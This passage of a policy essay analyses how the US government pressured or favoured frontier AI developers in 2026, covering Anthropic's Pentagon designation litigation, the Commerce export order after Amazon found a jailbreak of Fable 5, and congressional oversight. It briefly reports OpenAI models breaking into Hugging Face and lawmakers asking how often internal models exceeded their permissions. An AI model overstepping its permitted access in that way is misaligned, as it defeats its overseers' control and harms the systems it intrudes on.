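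Lin thought the officials' own conduct contradicted this fear. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and agencies were discussing how to use Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit had seemed friendlier to the government from the beginning. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That objection applies to every developer. The government conceded in the California case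 that Claude itself is no riskier than comparable models, which left distrust of the company as its only grounds for the designation.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential term.

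Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," she concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

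The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. She was also ruling on Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, and their insults, such as Trump's "radical left, woke company", are strong evidence of retaliation.

The courts disagree about why the government acted, and each court's account explains part of the evidence. Hegseth first made his threat in a private meeting, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract term. That supports the appeals court's account, although the quarrel had been in the news for weeks. But a dispute over military uses does not explain why Trump also banned Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth ordered contractors to stop unrelated business with the company, and Lin's account fits those measures better.

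On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, and Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott.

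### What happened when a developer refused

This dispute is close to a natural experiment. Four developers held similar awards, and one of them, Anthropic, refused a term. The government punished Anthropic and kept working with the other three. With only four developers, that could be a coincidence, but Hegseth told Anthropic in advance what would happen if it refused. Qwest's former chief executive could only allege a link between refusal and punishment.

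Anthropic's standing was therefore conditional, but the condition is unclear. The appeals court's view implies that Anthropic had to accept the Pentagon's terms, while Lin's implies that it had to avoid criticizing the government in public. Anthropic refused the terms and criticized the government at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which mattered more. The government also argued before Lin that Anthropic might have tampered with its models whatever contract it signed, which she took to mean that accepting the terms would not have protected it.

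The penalty also went far beyond normal treatment. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers, and a company that refuses its terms could expect to lose a contract. But officials knew about Anthropic's two limits when they granted it clearances, and their records listed no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2.

Lin thought the officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Because the punishment was public, it could also deter other suppliers. Industry associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. All seven companies that signed agreements by May accepted "any lawful use." Some might have accepted it anyway, since Hegseth had said in February that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns.

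Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein also filed a brief. Anthropic had gone to court and rallied public opinion, two of the tactics he had described.

The dispute provides much less evidence about secret briefings, because Anthropic refused to permit certain uses of its model rather than withholding information. Officials already had the model, and both sides argued their case in the press. It is unclear whether the government would punish a developer that quietly stopped telling the NSA about its research.

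The dispute suggests that briefings alone cannot restore a developer's standing. The Mythos briefings did not prevent the June export order, and the Pentagon kept defending the designation in court. On September 3, a week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

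The briefings did help Anthropic in court, however. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage.

### The NSA exception

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models even though it is part of the Pentagon. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles authorized this despite the designation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that other parts of the government also kept working with the company.

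For a while the NSA had few substitutes for Anthropic, mainly because of a shortage of chips. Spy agencies run their secret work on networks cut off from the internet, and those networks did not have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT require. Anthropic's Mythos works better on those chips but can also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA.

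In May, Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract for the NSA. According to officials, the contract did not contain the words "any lawful use," and it barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The White House was thus close to granting Anthropic one of the two limits that the Pentagon had punished the company for demanding. It also wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies. Officials said the limit on Americans' data was easy to concede because the law already restricts what the NSA and the CIA may collect about Americans.

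As the studies of defense contractors would predict, Anthropic got better terms from the agency that needed it most.

Wiles may also have granted the exception in return for early access to Mythos. Anthropic briefed officials before April 7, Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and Wiles had granted the exception by late May. But the NSA's need for a working model is enough to explain her decision, and no report says that either side tied the exception to further briefings. The exception was also limited, because the designation stayed in force everywhere else in the Pentagon.

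The White House also approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and the facilities to run them, and it moved $800 million from other budgets to start buying sooner. As of May, Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion. That sum is 45 times the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement, although most of it would presumably go to chipmakers and data center operators.

The new chips would also reduce Anthropic's leverage. Once the agencies have enough of them, they can run any company's model and will no longer need Anthropic's. That will take time, because the data centers for classified work do not exist yet. A developer in this position has strong leverage for perhaps a year or two, so it has reason to seek lasting written terms instead of relying on officials' gratitude.

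### What outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about the NSA exception comes from anonymous officials. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to discuss it with the Times because the work is classified, and a White House spokesman criticized the leaks without denying the request for chips.

Toh and Ayoub found that this secrecy is typical of military AI. Parts of the Pentagon with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. The military's inventories of AI systems are also secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. Congress and the public often cannot learn what kinds of systems the Pentagon buys, whether they work, or whether the military uses them within the laws of war.

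Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a full inventory would help adversaries decide what to attack. But companies also keep secrets about their systems, and Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon has enough data on these proprietary systems to check them properly. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems, and that technology executives are gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees products they sell.

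These gaps would make a patronage bargain hard to detect. To find out whether one developer got unusually good terms, a legislator would have to compare its contract with its competitors' contracts, and the most revealing ones are classified.

Penalties are easier for the public to see than favors. The law behind one of the two designations requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees and explain the decision. Hegseth did write to them, though his letters did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic's lawsuit then made public Michael's memo, the emails he and Amodei exchanged while their negotiations were failing, and an account of the February 24 meeting. A company that receives a favor has no reason to sue, so the contract that Anthropic and the NSA later worked out has not become public.

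## Export controls and antitrust: enforcement at the executive's discretion

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to shut off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. He did not publish the letter or need another department's approval to send it. He withdrew the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic made several promises to the government.

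### Power over one company at a time

Export control and antitrust officials can act against one company and leave its competitors alone, whereas most rules bind every company in an industry. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment, and that the government does not make them public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments review license applications but do not necessarily review these letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

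Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the law that companies use to challenge federal agencies in court. It also allowed the Commerce Department to withhold licensing information from the public. The chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request that information, but will do so only if they already suspect there is something to ask about.

Antitrust officials have similar freedom, and they rarely have to explain why they left a company alone.

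These powers would also suit a patronage bargain because officials can grant protection a little at a time. A two-year contract is awkward to cancel, but the Commerce Department can change a license requirement the day after a developer stops cooperating. This shortens each round of the repeated game, so a developer that cheats keeps a few days of protection instead of a quarter's and has less reason to cheat.

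### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times without objection from officials. The government had also helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

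Officials were already losing trust in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them foreign, for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a telecommunications firm in South Korea, had Chinese links. When the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications customer, it did so quickly, according to a person close to the developer. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

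On Thursday, June 11, during a White House call scheduled on another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a shutdown would hurt Amazon too, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected one.

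The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official said that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The accounts agree that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models itself, and that it had not done so when Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

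The letter required a license before any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### The case for the order

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds this concern plausible given the models' reported capabilities, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

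The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

No court settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic lasted long enough for two courts to rule on it, but courts may never rule on an order that officials lift within three weeks, and officials can use the same legal theory again.

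The technical case was weak, judged only by what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. It identified some software flaws and, in one instance, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask.

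Anthropic explained that it had set its safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak could unlock some of these without unlocking anything dangerous. But officials had reason to worry about the next jailbreak as well as this one, and Anthropic had spent two months warning publicly how dangerous an unrestricted Mythos could be. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought the company had written "the legal predicate" for the order in its own press releases.

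Others saw the order as another punishment after the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, and Kessler testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not a phone call. Lutnick's standing in the White House may also have been a motive. Axios reported that he had been out of favor and that the order restored his position, with one senior official praising him for "fixing a problem."

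### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, but by Thursday Politico reported work on a deal to restore access and create a joint method for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. Five senators later complained in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the two sides had negotiated "outside of public view."

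On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to his letter and for the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." He kept the right to change the list at any time.

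He withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His second letter to the company that month had mentioned one commitment, and the third listed three:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the most important sentence, in which Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." The law firm represented Legion and so had a side in the dispute, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the same condition from the copy Reuters saw.

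Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments. It promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its staff would help test them. It would also show agencies its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and give the government computing power for testing and research. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

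This exchange comes closer to a written bargain than anything else in Anthropic's dealings with the government. The company promised access and information, and Lutnick made continued relief depend on Anthropic keeping those promises. The exchange therefore passes the test of conditionality, which the Mythos briefings could not.

The arrangement differs from a patronage bargain in two ways. First, the relief was from a penalty that Lutnick himself had imposed less than three weeks earlier. Second, Anthropic announced its side of the arrangement the same day, so legislators could read the outline, although nobody published the detailed terms. The published commitments deal with hacking and misuse, and do not clearly require Anthropic to report how much its unreleased models speed up its research.

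### OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, including at White House meetings that Sam Altman attended in early June.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit describes a private agreement to limit access, but OpenAI announced the limit publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), where it attributed the limit to a government request and objected to making such a process the "long-term default." *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the approval process, OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and officials responded with feedback.

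On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Altman praised the government's technical abilities. He said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but it remains unclear what changed in the model or its safeguards.

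| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Order backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| When it came | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who kept access | Nobody | About 20 companies at first |
| Delay for the public | 19 days (June 12 to July 1) | 13 days (June 26 to July 9) |
| What the developer did | New safeguard and continuing commitments | Further testing and unspecified changes |

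OpenAI's gentler treatment is weak evidence that officials were rewarding it for cooperating. Anthropic had also given notice and let the government test its safeguards, and OpenAI still had to hold its model back after cooperating for a month. Delaying a release is also easier than recalling a product, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that turned down an informal request.

Both companies remained under government attention after their models were out. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that both companies now needed official approval for their lists of hacking-model partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

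### Export licenses with a price

In 2025 the administration had already asked for something in return for permission to export. In April it banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip and a similar AMD chip. In July it said it would approve the sales, but it held back the licenses until Nvidia's chief executive and Trump reached an agreement on August 6, according to the Tax Policy Center. Both companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*).

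The arrangement had obvious legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids the department to charge a fee for considering a license. The senior members of both parties on the House committee on China objected. John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, warned against giving the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, told reporters that export controls "aren't bargaining chips," according to Fortune (2025).

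The next deal had a firmer legal form. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. On January 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licenses for such chips case by case. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the 25 percent tariff that the government then put on advanced chips passing through the United States to foreign customers. The tariff applies to imports, so it is not an export tax, at least in form. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) calls it largely a condition for letting Nvidia sell to China.

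Nvidia said in February that it had a license for a limited number of H200s, subject to inspection in the United States and the 25 percent duty. It was not counting on any data center revenue from China that quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

These deals show that the administration would openly make an export decision depend on what a company gave in return. They do not show that it would accept secrets instead of money, because a share of revenue is recorded in accounts and is the same kind of benefit whichever company pays it.

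One way to judge such a deal is by whether the company's concessions reduce the danger that justified the restriction. A share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Anthropic's new safeguard addressed the jailbreak that officials complained about, and reporting malicious users clearly helps security. Anthropic's offer of computing power for government research is less closely related to the jailbreak.

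### How an antitrust settlement gets reviewed

The Justice Department can sue to block a merger that it thinks would harm competition. Most such disputes settle. Typically, the companies sell part of their business and a judge turns the terms into a consent decree.

Under the Tunney Act, which governed AT&T's 1982 settlement, the Justice Department must publish the proposed terms of an antitrust settlement and explain their likely effect on competition. The public has 60 days to comment before the judge rules. Judges usually defer to the department, partly because they cannot make prosecutors pursue a case well. The act does not apply when the department closes an investigation without suing or drops a case without a decree, so no judge reviews a favor granted in either of these ways.

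Companies must also disclose their contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those involving only their lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. This would reveal a lobbyist's visit to the White House, but not necessarily an intelligence official's call to the attorney general, because that conversation is within the government.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

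Such a conversation reportedly influenced a settlement in 2025. In January of that year the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networking equipment to large organizations. The department argued that the merged company and Cisco would together control more than 70 percent of the American market for this equipment.

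The department settled on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell a line of wireless products for smaller businesses and to license some of Juniper's software to competitors. The companies completed the merger within days, which the law allowed while the judge reviewed the settlement.

A month later Axios reported that American intelligence officials had favored the deal. They thought a stronger HPE could compete better with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and that blocking the merger would help China. Unlike the Pentagon's defense of AT&T in 1981, the agencies' interest in HPE became public only after the settlement.

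Lobbying is a competing explanation for the settlement. The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials in July, and one of them, Roger Alford, said publicly in August that well-connected lobbyists had won the settlement over the objections of the antitrust staff. The department said it had decided the case on its merits. Lobbying and a security argument could both have played a part, since a lobbyist for HPE would use the best argument available.

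The settlement went to Judge P. Casey Pitts in California for review. In November 2025 he allowed a group of Democratic state attorneys general who had criticized the deal to take part. He had not ruled by the end of that year. By then HPE had owned Juniper for six months, so if he had rejected the settlement, he would still have faced the harder task of undoing the merger.

If Axios' account is right, a security agency helped HPE in an antitrust case because the company was useful against China. No report suggests that HPE gave the agencies secret information in return, or that the help would have ended if HPE had stopped cooperating. This help resembles the Pentagon's support for AT&T more than a patronage bargain.

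### Antitrust and the frontier developers

No frontier developer is known to have received antitrust leniency or an antitrust exemption in return for security cooperation, though such leniency could easily stay hidden.

Google has the most to gain from such leniency, because judges have found that it illegally monopolized internet search and parts of online advertising. In March 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The withdrawal benefited both developers, but the department made it in a public court filing, citing the risk of unintended effects on a changing industry, and Anthropic had openly asked for it. Google's Pentagon award evidently did not bring it leniency either, since two months later, in September, the department was in court trying to make the company sell its advertising exchange.

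Congress has created some ways for companies to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defense if someone sues. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and the government must publish the agreement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act also contains an antitrust exemption, but it does not cover price fixing or dividing up markets.

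Developers increasingly have reason to want antitrust protection. As part of its June settlement, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it invited other developers to join. An agreement among competitors on when to withdraw a model may also restrict competition. Anthropic's announcement did not mention an antitrust exemption. Congress could easily examine a published exemption open to every developer, while a private assurance that nobody would sue would be much closer to Forrestal's promise to the telegraph companies.

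### Reward or pressure

Whether officials did a company a favor depends partly on how they would normally have treated it. Nvidia had faced a ban with at least a stated security purpose, and HPE a lawsuit that the government had a chance of winning, so both companies gained something. No AI model had needed an export license before June 12, so when Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic only regained what it had already had, and it had to promise more access than before to do so.

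The export episode therefore fits the theory of pressure better than the theory of reward. Kessler, the head of export controls, came close to saying so to Congress six weeks after Trump's June order made the confidential review voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

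Lutnick also gave up little by lifting the controls, and in the repeated game that makes an arrangement harder to break. But the threat to reimpose them has to remain believable, and a court could still rule that Commerce has no power over remote access.

The pressure may have served a legitimate purpose. A government that believes a product is helping foreign spies should be able to act within hours, and Anthropic has said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Lutnick's order would have been ordinary regulation if it had come with published reasons and a right of appeal, and had applied the same standard to every developer.

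Pressure may also keep a company quiet, though a company under pressure would seem more likely to complain to Congress than one receiving favors. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic publicly said that the order did not meet its standard of a transparent and fair process. By June 30 it was describing a "constructive resolution" and looking forward to closer collaboration. It still called for strong regulation that applied equally to every developer, but it now had two models on sale that Lutnick could restrict again with a letter.

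## The congressional record: what lawmakers were told and what they did

If briefing security agencies shielded developers from Congress, lawmakers should have been among the last to hear about the most powerful models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described their best hacking models to committee staff within weeks of the Mythos announcement, but senators who work on AI learned of the June export order from the news.

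### The briefings of April and May

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefings covered Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it held several briefings for House and Senate committees that week and one for the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on "model capabilities and their national security implications."

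In May, Anthropic executives gave the committee's members a live demonstration of Mythos. An aide told Government Executive that it was one of the first such demonstrations for Congress (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). Separately, General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, briefed Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

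This is strong evidence that Anthropic was not trying to keep Mythos's abilities a secret between itself and the executive branch. Anthropic briefed officials before its April 7 announcement, so they did hear before the committee's staff, but by no more than about nine weeks, since Anthropic's own employees only got the model on February 24.

Anthropic also had something to gain from these meetings, because it was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation and needed allies in Congress. Members asked whether the dispute was affecting other agencies' use of its models, and the aide said afterward that federal agencies should be able to use the most advanced American models. A developer that the executive branch protects has less reason to seek support in Congress, so Anthropic's openness in the spring of 2026 is a poor guide to how a favored company would behave.

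The companies were also free to choose what to talk about. According to the published accounts, the two briefings covered hacking, the protection of water systems and other infrastructure, computer chips, and Chinese attempts to copy American models. The accounts do not mention the models' effect on the companies' own research. Because the April briefings were classified, the staff could not freely tell colleagues drafting AI bills what they had heard.

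### The export order and the framework

Lawmakers got no such preparation for the order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday, June 12. Politico interviewed roughly a dozen of them the following week, and several had not yet received a formal briefing (*White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, reposted by Simple News Channel). Ted Cruz, whose Senate Commerce Committee handles AI policy, said on Monday that he had seen only "what's been reported in the press." Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, said much the same on Tuesday in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, adding that he would withhold judgment until he had heard the reasoning.

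Four days is a short wait, and the Senate Banking Committee, not either senator's panel, oversees export controls. Their remarks show that the administration acted without preparing Congress, but not that it refused to explain itself. Still, Amazon's chief executive, who had told officials about the jailbreak, probably knew more at that point about the reasons for the order than either senator did.

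On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask about his legal authority, the technical evidence and the conditions for restoring access (Representative Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They requested an answer by June 26, which was also the day Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos 5 again. By the time Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, testified to a House committee in July, Lutnick had already settled with Anthropic, and lawmakers could no longer influence the outcome.

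Lawmakers were also slow to learn the terms of the confidential review. Axios reported that when officials presented the finished framework to companies in August, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the participants had to rely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." A committee could have read the unpublished text privately, though Axios reported in August that policymakers outside the process would be left guessing.

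### The letters of August 2026

On August 3 five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and four other senior officials. One of the five was Warner, as Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) points out, so even a senator whom the NSA director had briefed on Mythos wanted to know how the administration made its decisions. The letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, contains nine questions:

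1. What public process and standards determine whether a model is too risky?
2. Which laws will officials use to restrict models?
3. Which agencies and officials decide?
4. Can independent experts take part in the testing?
5. How can a company contest a decision?
6. What are the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions?
7. What legal authority lets officials ask a developer to change a model, and how do they record such requests?
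8. How will officials avoid cutting off legitimate users?
9. Could the government's actions so far push customers toward Chinese models?

The seventh question comes closest to addressing a bargain. It covers changes that officials request "formally or informally," including when a company faces an export control or another penalty for refusing. A full answer would reveal pressure of the kind Anthropic faced in June, but officials could answer honestly without mentioning favors, such as a contract they had awarded or an investigation they had dropped.

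The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply and asked for an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress delegated to it, such as export controls.

Two days later, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about unreleased AI models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), published by his office, gives the full text. Banks worried that such models fall through an "undisclosed models loophole," because most testing takes place just before a product goes on sale. He asked how well companies protect these models from Chinese theft, how a new regulator might cover them, and when companies expected AI to speed up AI research substantially. He requested a briefing for his staff within 60 days, by early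 October.

Other lawmakers wrote directly to OpenAI, whose models had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity sent a joint letter on July 31 (Ogles and Ramirez, 2026). The chairman, Andy Ogles, had said after an April briefing on manipulated AI models that Congress was "light years behind."

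On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues followed with 23 questions in a letter published by his office (2026). They asked how often OpenAI's internal models had exceeded their permissions in the past year, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government agency. An accurate answer would have shown whether the executive branch knew about incidents that Congress did not know about.

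OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar called the response insufficient, mainly because OpenAI had not released the logs of the attack. It had instead pointed him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments that were already public. Even so, Casar wrote that the reply revealed significant security errors.

### What Congress knows about internal acceleration

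No developer is publicly known to have briefed a congressional committee specifically on its internal acceleration. Lawmakers have had to learn about it from publications and outside witnesses.

Any legislator could read Anthropic's published figures on AI progress, so no agency had exclusive knowledge of the general trend. In early June the company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the company's regular tests of how much its models can speed up a small AI training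 program, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

A few lawmakers were already interested. *Congress Asks Better Questions* (thezvi) reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about strategic surprise from automated research at an earlier House hearing on competition with China. The most direct testimony came on September 30, 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to automate the whole research process. He put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent and said both companies reportedly spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He had worked on forecasts at OpenAI but had resigned, so he was citing outside estimates, not current company records.

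Sam Altman may have come closer to the subject in private. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story from July 22, reported that he planned to brief the administration and lawmakers the following week. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said part of the meetings would deal with how the new models would affect work, though that could have meant customers' work and not work inside OpenAI's own laboratory.

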